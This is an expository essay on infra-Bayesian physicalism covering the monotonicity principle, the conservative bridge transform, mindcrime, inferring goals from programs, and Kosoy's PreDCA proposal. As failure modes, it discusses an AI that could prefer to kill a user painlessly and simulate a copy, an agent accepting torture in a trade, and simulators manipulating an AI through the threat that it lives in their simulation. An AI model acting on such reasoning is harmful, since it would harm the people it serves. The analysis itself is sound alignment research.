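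This is plausible as a claim about evolution, but it gives up one of the theory's main attractions, a common domain for the goals of people and AIs. If human goals are not physicalist, somebody has to translate them before an AI can share them, and the translation will lose whatever the principle forbids. The extra component also seems irrelevant to the sealed world, because a person who objects to that world isn't worried about waking up in it.

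The second possibility was that something is wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple repair, which keeps only those members of the bridge transform that leave as much as possible unrealized, along with their averages. The agent would then assume that a program doesn't run unless it has evidence otherwise. But in the case of the sealed box, the coarse hypothesis would imply that the program on the chip doesn't run, and the finer one would contradict it. Kosoy and Appel expected this to harm the agent's ability to learn in some way. Changing the formalism has still been the most fruitful of the four responses, since *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* revised the bridge transform in 2025 and removed the monotonicity principle.

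The essay *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the problem to something more basic, planning for the worst case. It describes an agent offered a trade in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a man and tortures him for a hundred years. The essay assumes only that the badness of torturing exact copies of someone grows more slowly than their number. If it grows as the square root, the first copy adds 1 to the total. But an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it might plan as if a trillion copies of this man were already being tortured there. One more would add only about 0.0000005. The agent doesn't assume that there are unobserved ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the trade.

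An ordinary expected-value maximizer might also believe in a vast universe, but it would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. Kosoy replied that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes that assumption for the sake of refinement, but infra-Bayesianism in general doesn't. This seems right, since an infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses described the inside of quarks in enough detail would refuse the bargain.

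A reader of the essay gave another diagnosis, that pessimism is sensible in most places because random damage usually makes things worse, but random damage is an improvement in a minefield or a world designed to maximize suffering. The reader proposed setting the zero of the utility scale at the state that random disturbance eventually produces, and having the worst case pull outcomes toward that state instead of toward the greatest possible suffering. The reader didn't know how much of the existing mathematics would still hold after this change.

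Kosoy and Appel's third response is that no agent can be certain that death is final. An agent has never died before, so if its prior is open-minded, it gives some probability to hypotheses under which its experience continues. Suppose that final death has a loss of 10, and that the agent gives a 30% probability to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0. Its expected loss from dying is then 7, so it prefers death to a life with a loss of 8. Giving some of the remaining 70% to unpleasant afterlives would not raise the expected loss, because none of them can be worse than final death. On this reading, a person who sometimes prefers death has a monotone loss function and a prior biased against believing in death.

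The arithmetic is consistent, but it doesn't describe what most such people think. A patient who asks to die usually wants the pain to stop, and may be quite sure that nothing will follow. If the preference came from hope of an afterlife, it should fade as the patient learned more about how the brain produces experience. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish, since the destruction of the world might not be final either. But this gives nobody a reason to stop the engineer from starting the sealed simulation.

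The last option is to accept the consequences, which Kosoy and Appel argue might do little harm in practice. They imagine an AI that learns its user's loss function and acts on the monotone version of it. The AI would choose badly if it had to pick between destroying everything and an even worse future, but something must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice. It would also have little incentive to create misery for its own sake, because a universe with limited resources can run only so many computations, and each miserable life takes the place of a happy one. If the agent has the losses in the first column of the table and there is room for only one run, it chooses the green room, just as an agent that hated red would.

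This defence covers only misery that competes with something better. In the bargain over the ice cream, torture is accepted in exchange for something good and doesn't displace anything. Kosoy and Appel give another exception themselves, in which an AI that has to find a compromise between Alice and Bob might create two disconnected worlds, one for each of them. If Alice's world is full of things that Bob regards as atrocities, this could be far worse for Bob than the AI believes, because her world can't count against the plan in the AI's version of his loss function. The choice between a bad existence and none is also more common than they suggest. A vet faces it whenever an animal is in pain and can't recover, and an AI with a monotone version of the vet's values would never see the animal's death as a mercy.

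Kosoy has also considered a more radical way to accept the principle, which is that people may be wrong to think hell is worse than death. If only a person's best-off future copy matters, one can imagine that there is always a dead copy, and that the person's experience passes to it whenever the living copy's fate becomes worse than death. Those in hell would then feel nothing. It is hard to see what could support this idea apart from the wish to keep the principle.

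*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* strongly opposes accepting the consequences in any form. It also opposes relying on such assumptions to build a powerful AI that maximizes a utility function. Kosoy replied that the theory is a direction for research, and that nobody is yet close to being confident enough in its philosophical assumptions to build such an AI.

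## Allowing computations that are better not run

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* builds a revised theory on a version of Kosoy and Appel's simple repair, in which the agent, unless it has evidence otherwise, assumes that a program doesn't run. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics.

### Which beliefs about running programs are acceptable

The original theory starts with beliefs about physics and uses the bridge transform to derive beliefs about pairs (y, α), where y gives the programs' outputs and α records what the universe runs. The revision first asks which beliefs about these pairs make sense at all, whatever physics they come from. It calls them computationalist hypotheses. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Λ on pairs (y, α) that satisfies two conditions:

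1. Λ gives weight only to pairs in which y belongs to α.
2. For every contribution θ in Λ and every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ is also in Λ, where

$$\theta_s(y',\alpha) = \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'} \theta(y,\alpha) \ \text{ if } y' \in \alpha, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3. Under the first condition, (3, {1, 2}) can't have any weight, because the physical world can't rule out the outputs that programs actually have. Under the second condition, if Λ contains the contribution with all its weight on (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also contain those with all their weight on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). If the physical world leaves three possibilities open, the agent must treat each as possibly correct. But Λ can contain the contribution on (1, {1}) without the other two. An agent can therefore be sure that 7 ×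 9 is 63, but only in a universe where something has computed it.

The second condition also connects programs to each other. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, a laboratory simulates a storm if a certain large number is prime, and doesn't if it isn't. If nothing had tested the number, α would contain computational universes with both answers. We could then change the answer in y without changing α, and therefore without changing the storm. The hypothesis would have to allow a storm when the number isn't prime, which contradicts it. So something must have tested the number. (If the program that does the testing is replaced by one with more than two possible outputs, the universe may run it only partly.) Similarly, if a hypothesis implies that two programs always have the same output, the universe runs both or neither.

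Neither condition lets us replace α with a smaller set, and that replacement was the source of the monotonicity principle. Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1. The hypothesis that nothing runs it gives weight only to (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). This hypothesis meets both conditions, but in the original theory the agent would also have had to allow (0, {0}), where the program runs.

An agent averages its hypotheses using its prior, so the average of two acceptable hypotheses should ideally be acceptable too. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that intersections and finite averages of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. It describes such results as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

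### The conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs a way to get from physics to one of these hypotheses. The revision keeps the original bridge transform, now called liberal, as the first step of a new one. Given a joint belief Θ about computations and physics, the conservative bridge transform CBr(Θ) is built as follows:

1. Calculate the liberal transform Br(Θ), whose members are contributions on triples (y, α, x).
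2. Keep only the maximal members. A member is maximal if we can't add weight to it, or move weight from α to a larger set, and still have a member of Br(Θ).
3. For each maximal member and every function s, include the contribution we get by changing y to s(y) and discarding the weight wherever s(y) is not in α.
4. Add all weighted averages, all limits, and every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of these.

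The second step makes the transform conservative, since a larger α means the universe runs less. Selecting the maximal members might have broken the second condition for computationalist hypotheses, so the third step restores it. The last step only ensures that the result is an ultracontribution. It lets us reduce weights but not shrink α.

If we forget the physical state x, CBr(Θ) is always a computationalist hypothesis. Proposition 3 adds that applying the transform again changes nothing. For the second application, we treat α itself as the physical state. If Λ is a computationalist hypothesis, then

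$$\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{CBr}(\Lambda) = \Lambda,$$

where pr stands for forgetting the physical state. Once the agent has worked out which facts about computations the world contains, it can't extract more by treating those facts as a world of their own.

Every computationalist hypothesis is its own conservative transform, so every such hypothesis is the conservative transform of some belief about physics (Corollary 1). The conservative transform can therefore produce the hypotheses on which certain programs don't run, while the liberal transform can't produce any of them.

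### The lamp under both transforms

In the lamp example, the lamp is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1 if the program outputs 0, and these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 if it outputs 1. Suppose an agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't.

Under the liberal transform, one possibility is that the program certainly runs, so the worst-case expected loss is 1. The conservative transform removes this possibility. Suppose the output is 0. The most weight that can go on "unrealized" is 0.3 when the lamp is green and 0.1 when it is red, the smaller of the two probabilities in each case. If a contribution puts less weight there, we can move some from {0} to {0, 1}, so it isn't maximal. The weight left on "realized" is then

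$$(0.9 - 0.3) + (0.1 - 0.1) = 0.6.$$

If the output is 1, the same calculation gives (0.3 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.1), which is also 0.6, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.6. The agent previously allowed for any probability from 0.6 to 1 that the program runs, and it now uses the lowest, 0.6.

We can also check Proposition 3 on this example. Suppose a display shows the program's output with probability 0.6 and is otherwise blank. The display's distributions for outputs 0 and 1 overlap only in the blank state, which has probability 0.4, so the transform gives 0.6 again.

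If somebody cuts the wire, so that the lamp has the same probabilities whatever the program outputs, the results are as follows:

| What the agent wants | Wire | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program to run | Connected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The program to run | Cut | 1 | 1 |
| The program not to run | Connected | 1 | 0.6 |
| The program not to run | Cut | 1 | 0 |

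The agent that wants the program not to run now has a reason to cut the wire and would accept a loss of up to 0.6 to do it. Nothing changes for the agent that wants the program to run.

The figure of 0.6 is based on contributions with a total weight of one. Taken literally, the definition also keeps some with less weight. One of them puts 27/35 on "output 0, green, realized", and for output 1 it puts 3/70 on "green, unrealized" and 1/10 on "red, unrealized". Its total weight is about 0.91, but it is maximal. If we moved any of the 27/35 to "unrealized" and then exchanged the two outputs, the result would no longer fit the agent's beliefs about the lamp. The strict worst case is therefore 27/35, or about 0.77. This looks like a side effect of allowing missing weight, and it doesn't affect the other rows of the table, but it suggests that the definition may need another adjustment.

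### Worlds worse than nothing

Under the conservative transform, the agent acts on its loss as written instead of a monotone version of it. For example, without the transform, the agent that hates the red room accepts a run in both rooms, because it assigns a loss of 7 to accepting and 9 to refusing. With the transform, if nothing in its hypotheses depends on its program when it refuses, it assigns a loss of 5 to refusing, and refuses. For the same reason, an agent can object to starting a sealed simulation full of misery, and a vet's AI can treat an animal's death as a mercy.

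The change also helps with the AI that could either help an ill user, with a 90% chance of success, or simulate a healthy copy of the user. Suppose its loss is 0.5 if the universe doesn't run the user's good year, plus 0.5 if it runs a year of illness. Helping has an expected loss of 0.1, since failure has a 10% chance and gives a loss of 1. Simulating gives a loss of 0.5, because the real user is still ill. The AI therefore helps, whereas a monotone loss gave it no reason to prevent the year of illness.

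However, the AI could do even better by killing the user painlessly and then running the simulation, which would bring its loss to 0. The monotonicity principle had at least one safety advantage, since under it no agent could prefer the destruction of everything it valued to any other outcome. Without the principle, an agent whose loss function overestimates how much people suffer might conclude that it should end their lives. Designers now have to correctly specify how a bad life compares with no life, which the principle used to determine.

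### Losses over several copies

Kosoy and Appel's recipe for a selfish agent with several copies counts only the best-off copy. Other rules were already possible in 2021. A reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* asked whether a monotone loss could be built by summing a non-positive contribution from each computation, and Kosoy replied that a sum over programs would work. Because no contribution could be positive, an extra computation could be good or neutral but never bad. The revision allows contributions of either sign, and also allows averages.

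Suppose an agent has a pleasant life with a loss of 1, and somebody makes ninety-nine copies of it and mistreats each in a different way, giving each a loss of 9. (Exact copies would still count only once.) For the sum, suppose a life with a loss of 5 is neutral, and each life counts by how far its loss is above or below 5.

| Rule | The pleasant life alone | With the ninety-nine copies |
|---|---|---|
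| Best-off copy | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 8.92 |
| Worst-off copy | 1 | 9 |
| Sum relative to a neutral life | −4 | 392 |

The agent objects to the copies under every rule except the first. The theory doesn't specify which of the others to use, and they give different results in easier cases. If we add a second life, with a loss of 2, alongside the pleasant one, the average loss rises from 1 to 1.5, so an agent that averages would prefer that the second life not exist, even though it is nearly as pleasant as the first. The sum falls from −4 to −7, so an agent that sums would prefer that it exist.

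### Mindcrime

An AI might predict how somebody will react to bad news by simulating that person. If the simulation is detailed enough to have experiences, and the news is distressing, then the AI has caused suffering just by thinking, a harm called mindcrime. To a physicalist agent, a person simulated in its own memory counts as much as the same computation in a brain. It can therefore represent this harm naturally, but only if its loss can rise when it runs an additional computation.

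For example, suppose a medical AI has to decide how to tell a patient about a diagnosis. It can make a rough forecast of the patient's reaction or run a detailed simulation. The simulation would let it choose better words, which would reduce the patient's distress from 3 to 1, but the simulated patient's distress would add 10.

| Method | Patient's distress | Simulated distress | Actual loss | Loss as evaluated under the liberal transform |
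|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough forecast | 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Detailed simulation | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Under the liberal transform, the AI assumes that, whatever the AI does, the distressing simulation might be running somewhere. The extra 10 appears in both rows, so the AI runs the simulation to get slightly better wording. Under the conservative transform, it makes the rough forecast, as long as it has no reason to think the simulation is already running.

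The forecast can still be useful because partial realization allows the AI to rule out a cheerful response from the patient without learning the exact response. Only an exact prediction requires running the program in full.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims that the theory handles mindcrime by default, but the theory only tracks which programs are run. Somebody still has to specify which programs suffer. Those programs need detailed outputs, because otherwise a reliable forecast would count as running them and the AI would avoid harmless guesses. A program can also be partially realized by something between a guess and a full simulation. A simulation that determines 99% of the patient's responses doesn't realize the whole program, but it may still hurt someone. The loss function has to set the harm for each of these intermediate cases.

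### More information can add possibilities

Kosoy and Appel wanted to keep the property that when an agent rules out some of what it considered possible, its beliefs about which programs run don't acquire new possibilities. The liberal transform guarantees this, but the conservative transform doesn't.

The counterexample has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. At first the agent is completely ignorant. Under the conservative transform, this means that nothing depends on which universe is correct, so α is {1, 2}. The agent then learns that universe 1 is correct. This belief is strictly more informative, but α must now be {1}, which the agent had previously excluded. The liberal transform allows {1} from the start.

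If the agent's loss is 1 when α is {1} and 0 when it is {1, 2}, learning the fact raises its worst-case loss from 0 to 1, even though the physical world has only one state and so cannot have changed. As with the unconnected lamp, the problem is that certainty about an output counts as running the program. The liberal transform has the same flaw, but its loss is 1 both before and after, so learning the fact does not make the agent's loss worse.

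More detailed physics can cause such surprises too. In the example of the sealed box, an agent that relies on the hypothesis about the weight alone concludes that the program on the chip doesn't run. If it wants the program not to run, it expects a loss of 0, but the actual loss is 1. Planning for the worst case was attractive mainly because an agent with a correct but incomplete hypothesis would never do worse than it expected. The conservative transform removes this guarantee for agents that want programs not to run.

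The agent can protect itself by treating hidden chips as separate hypotheses. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis about the weight alone and 0.01 to one with a chip, its expected loss is 0.01. This is more sensible than 0 or 1, and it resembles how people think about possible hidden suffering. But the number depends entirely on the prior, and weighing the box more times won't change it.

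### Whether such an agent can learn

In 2021, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* predicted that a change like this would harm learning, and Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle is partly right about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, for instance by finding a machine that displays its output, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, because a machine it hasn't found might be running it. The revision lets an agent believe that a program isn't running, but the belief has to come from its prior. This limits what anyone could prove about an agent whose goal is to prevent certain computations, since the agent may never find out that it has failed.

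Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents that concerns mathematics instead of the physical world. An agent can't safely learn about the physical world by trying everything, because some mistakes are irreversible. But it can run as many computations as its resources allow. The proposed agent has a simulator that runs computations, a learner that chooses which ones to run and studies the results, and a controller that then acts in the world using a program the learner has written. The agent learns successfully if its average loss approaches that of the best available policy as its computing resources grow.

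The definition deliberately ignores the side effects of computations on the simulator, including mindcrime, because an agent that took them into account couldn't experiment freely. The agent therefore disregards, while it learns, the harm that the conservative transform makes it possible to express. Ogren suggests a similar compromise, in which the agent ignores mindcrime on one trusted computer and avoids it everywhere else. That would make learning easier, but the most detailed simulations are likely to run on the trusted computer. Kosoy hopes that the agent could modify itself to become safer once it is deployed, but this wouldn't help anyone who had already suffered during training.

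Nobody has yet turned the sketch into a theorem about what physicalist agents can learn. Ogren's other open problems include finding a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, which would show whether the conservative transform is the right one. Several proofs about quantum mechanics also rely on the monotonicity principle, so somebody would have to redo them. Kosoy has called the solution to the monotonicity problem "seemingly satisfactory", and the hedge is reasonable because without a theory of learning nobody can tell how much harm the failure of refinement does.

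## Inferring a utility function from a program

So far, designers have supplied the agent's loss function. The reverse problem is to start with a program and infer its loss function. Anyone who wants to build an AI that shares a person's goals has to solve some version of this problem, because nobody can write those goals down. Most work on this problem uses utilities or rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.

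The basic obstacle is that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. If a man walks to work on Mondays and takes the bus on other days, he maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly this behaviour and 0 to everything else. A falling stone likewise maximizes the function that assigns 1 to falling.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour isn't enough to rule out these contrived-looking functions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would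 do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a man takes care of his health but smokes every evening. All of these pairs explain his policy:

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Health | Sensibly, except when he craves a cigarette |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that would be the same whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what he does | As badly as possible |
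| Illness | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
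2. If he wants nothing, wants exactly what he does or wants to avoid exactly that, the pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. These three pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair can be.
3. The pair on which he wants health also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the pair is probably longer.
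4. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours the three absurd pairs.
5. Even if the third step is wrong, the pair on which he wants illness is only a few bits longer than the one on which he wants health, because it just reverses two signs.

If the sensible pair is 900 bits longer than an absurd one, the prior favours the absurd one by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about human judgement. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include such details. The other steps follow in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fifth step is probably the most damaging, because it requires no judgement about which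 pairs are sensible.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. If we also count running time, the planner that follows fixed habits is still only about as complex as the policy itself. If we require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we can still meet that requirement by combining two absurd planner-reward pairs, using fixed habits in some situations and a contrived reward in the others.

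The wrong choice could lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. For any policy that an AI might follow, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement leads a man to buy a watch, one pair implies that he wanted the watch once he saw the advertisement, and another implies that the advertisement made him act against his own wishes, even though his behavior is the same in both cases.

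Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Bayesian methods need them too. Oesterheld (2016) used Bayes' theorem to extract utility functions from an agent inside a cellular automaton, as part of a formal version of preference utilitarianism. Applying the theorem requires the probability of the agent's behaviour given each utility function, which depends on how the agent plans.

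Reading an agent's program can provide evidence about its goals that its behaviour doesn't. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Few hands could beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently. If she calls, she might want the money and be judging by the cards, or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. In the first case, her program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. In the second, it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. We could tell the two programs apart by reading the code, but only if we knew what its variables stood for, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

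### Scoring a program against a given goal

Kosoy believes that behaviour can reveal an agent's goals after all. The approach starts with an easier problem, which is to measure how well a program pursues a goal that we already have in mind. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory defines the physicalist intelligence of a program G as

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\,L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G^*)\,\right].$$

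G* is the policy that G follows, and L_pol is the loss of a policy under a given prior and loss function. ξ is the probability distribution from which we draw random policies. The formula expresses, in bits, the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the program. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program's intelligence is −log₂(1/1024), or 10 bits.

For example, suppose a robot has to sort ten kinds of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its loss is the number of kinds it gets wrong. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the ten kinds. If we choose among them with equal probability, the scores are as follows:

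| Kinds sorted correctly | Policies that do at least as well | Intelligence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

The score depends on the goal. A robot that gets every kind right scores 10 for sorting correctly and 0 for sorting incorrectly.

The score also depends on ξ. A robot that calls every mushroom edible would score 10 for the goal of calling everything edible, which is too high for a robot that doesn't distinguish between mushrooms. Kosoy and Appel suggest choosing ξ to favour policies with short programs. If one in eight policies drawn from ξ then called everything edible, the robot would score only 3.

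An ideal agent would presumably have an infinite score, but Kosoy and Appel found no obvious way to define such an agent within their theory, partly because the score isn't defined for an agent that no program can implement. They expect programs with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist once the theory covers unlimited time. Such a program could get its own code by quining and then search all policies for a nearly optimal one.

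Physicalist intelligence alone can't determine which goal a program has. A broken robot that labels the ten kinds at random and then keeps those labels scores 10 for the goal of using exactly those labels. To rule this out, the measure has to penalize complicated goals.

### Charging for the complexity of the goal

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does this with the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. It applies to Cartesian agents, and defines the agency of a policy π as

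$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left[\ \min_{\pi' \text{ does as well as } \pi} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\ \right].$$

U is a computable utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's Solomonoff prior. "Does as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π under U and this prior. For each U and M, we subtract the length of U and M from the length of the simplest policy that does as well. The agency of π is the highest result (strictly, the least upper bound). The utility functions that reach or nearly reach it are the natural candidates for what the agent wants.

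Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. The goal of health, together with a prior, takes 5,000 bits, and no policy shorter than 600,000 bits looks after his health as well as he does. A policy of always doing the same thing takes 100 bits. The explanations of his behaviour then score roughly as follows:

| Proposed goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Length of goal and prior | Difference |
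|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 600,000 | 5,000 | 595,000 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| To do exactly what he does | At most 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | At most 0 |
| To avoid exactly what he does | 100 | 1,000,000 | −999,900 |
| Illness | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |

For any agent, the contrived goal of doing exactly what that agent does scores at most about zero. The agent's policy π does as well as itself, so the first term can't exceed K(π). But describing the contrived goal requires describing π, so the second term is about K(π).

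By the same reasoning, a policy's agency can't be much greater than the length of its description. Kosoy therefore interprets the measure as the number of bits in the description that contribute to agency. A long description isn't enough for a high score. Tossing a coin a million times almost certainly produces a sequence with no description much shorter than a million bits, but Kosoy conjectures that a policy generated at random will have little agency on average.

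Kosoy's measure is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their pairs have to reproduce the policy exactly, so the sensible pair has to describe every mistake. Kosoy's measure doesn't require this, because it depends only on how hard it would be to do as well as the policy does. But it also relies on the assumption that agents tend to do well by their own goals, which rules out the man who wants illness and plans backwards. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though mild.

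Kosoy also defines behaviour broadly. Agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism have a computer, so their policies include which programs they run on it. If the two versions of Alice do their calculations on this computer, their policies differ even though both call. Kosoy describes such a policy as reflecting the agent's conscious thoughts.

### Whether the goal is unique

An inferred goal is of little use if many others fit equally well. Kosoy first considered a perfect agent with a known prior, and conjectured that its policy determines its utility function, up to changes that don't affect any choice. That is, if the same policy is optimal for two utility functions, then near any possible history one function should equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

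This conjecture is false. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that an AI that plays Go would presumably keep the same winning strategy if the utility of some strange position changed from −1 to −1.01. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy starts by going left. If we set the utility of everything that could happen after going right to zero, going left is still best. The same policy is therefore optimal for both utility functions, even though they assign very different utilities to what happens on the right. Other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

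An AI meant to help someone may not need to infer a unique utility function for that person. In an earlier conjecture, Kosoy required only that if two goals both explain a highly intelligent agent, the best policy for one should be nearly optimal for the other. Kosoy now thinks the formal version of this is false too, but that a different version may work.

Even if a uniqueness theorem holds for perfect agents, an AI that infers a person's goals might serve them worse than the person's own choices do. We can presumably infer a goal exactly only as the agent's score goes to infinity, but such an agent is already optimal, so a better planner with the same abilities can't help it. The people we want to help have finite scores, so the inferred goal will contain some error. Suppose a woman's own choices achieve 70% of what is possible by her real goals. An AI that perfectly optimizes a slightly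 wrong version of those goals might achieve only 60% by the same measure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges this problem and suggests giving the AI other advantages, such as a faster computer.

### Simple optimizers that run for too long

Another reader noticed that the measure may give very capable agents a low score, because a short program can choose extremely well if it has unlimited time. For example, a program that examines every possible game of chess needs little more than the rules and a search procedure, though it would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. This program plays perfectly, so it does as well as any champion whose goal is to beat a perfect opponent. The first term of the measure is then at most the length of this program, and chess skill adds almost nothing to the champion's score.

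More generally, a program can approximate the best policy for U, with a number n that sets how long it searches. A short formula can define an enormous n, so the program is only slightly longer than the description of U. Subtracting the complexity of U from the program's length therefore leaves almost nothing. This isn't a proof, because some policies do better than any such approximation, and Kosoy's measure assigns them high scores. But a realistic agent is unlikely to follow such a policy.

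Kosoy accepts the point and regards the measure as a toy model, which a realistic version would replace with one that also counts computation. Kosoy earlier proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much as storing n bits. However, if each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a search of 10¹²⁰ steps adds only about 400 bits. That is very little compared with a chess program of a million bits, so each doubling would have to add much more. Kosoy's proposal doesn't specify how much, and the score would depend on that amount.

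The measure is also uncomputable, because no algorithm can calculate K for every input. We can find upper bounds on K by looking for shorter programs, but this doesn't give a reliable bound on agency, because finding a shorter policy that does as well lowers the estimate, while finding a shorter description of the goal raises it. Using the measure, for instance to find a human user among the programs a universe runs, would require an approximation with well-understood errors. Kosoy's later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists progress on quantum mechanics, learning and bargaining between agents, but none on this measure.

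### Whether humans have utility functions

A common objection is that humans have no utility function to infer. Behavioural economists have found many cases in which people's choices contradict each other, and some psychologists think a person is made up of several agents with different goals. People also change their minds predictably over time, as when someone sets an early alarm and then switches it off.

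Kosoy finds the evidence from behavioural economics unconvincing, partly because much of it may not replicate. Kosoy also argues that people who learn about their irrational behaviour recognise it as irrational, and change it if the stakes justify the effort. This suggests that the behaviour comes from limited time, limited information or random noise, not from what people fundamentally want. If a person does consist of several agents, the agents may cooperate well enough to behave like one. If they don't, the theory may need an extension, but Kosoy prefers to start with the simplest model and change it only when it clearly fails.

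Another reply is that asking whether an AI is good for people means assuming that people have values it could serve. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this assumption to talking about the sun's centre of mass. The centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use it.

Suppose we add to the smoker's goal that he enjoys a cigarette every evening, which takes another 50 bits. He now comes closer to achieving his goal, so a policy that does as well might need 610,000 bits instead of 600,000. The score rises from 595,000 to 604,950, so by this measure he wants to smoke. But his policy also includes what he would do if somebody offered him a pill that removed the craving. If he would take it, the added clause fits his behaviour less well, and the goal of health alone might score higher.

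This works only if the smoker would respond consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values depend on things as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the smoker would accept the pill after one conversation and refuse it after another, his policy contains both responses, and it isn't clear which is the mistake.

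Kosoy's argument about purpose shows that we need some concept of human values, but not that the concept has to be a utility function. Someone might have real values and still have no settled preference between two careers. The comparison with the sun also works only if the ambiguity is small. Astronomers who draw the sun's boundary in different places will calculate nearly the same centre. But two utility functions could agree about every choice a person is likely to face and still lead an AI with far more options to pursue very different futures.

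## The PreDCA proposal for adopting a human user's values

Even if we could infer a goal from a program despite these difficulties, an AI meant to serve someone would still have to find that person's program among all the others the universe runs. In 2022, Kosoy published a proposal for this called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The designers would give the AI a mathematical definition of "what the user wants", and the AI would work out what the definition refers to. They wouldn't list the user's values or train the AI on examples of them.

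The definition uses the bridge transform to determine which programs run under each hypothesis about the universe, and a measure of agency to determine which of those programs are agents and what their goals are.

### Detecting and classifying precursors

In the 2022 version, an agent H is a precursor of the AI's program G if H could have followed some policy under which the universe would never have run G. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor. So are her parents, and perhaps a wolf that failed to eat one of her ancestors. Under each hypothesis, the AI goes through three stages:

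1. It detects its precursors.
2. It classifies them. Humans are benign, animals and earlier AIs are irrelevant, and anything that is clearly none of these is malign. If there is a malign precursor, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.
3. It assists the humans by inferring their utility functions and pursuing some combination of them.

The second stage exists because the AI might suspect that it lives in a simulation. Somebody who wanted to control a powerful AI could simulate everything it sees and, from some moment on, make the outcome depend on whether it does what they want. The simulators need no contact with our world, because the AI in our world may do what they want if it thinks it may be in their simulation. But they could have decided not to run the simulation, so under that hypothesis they are precursors of the AI, and classifying them as malign removes the hypothesis.

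The AI also has to combine the goals it infers under different hypotheses. Kosoy suggested either rescaling the utility functions to make them comparable or choosing the policy by a vote weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability.

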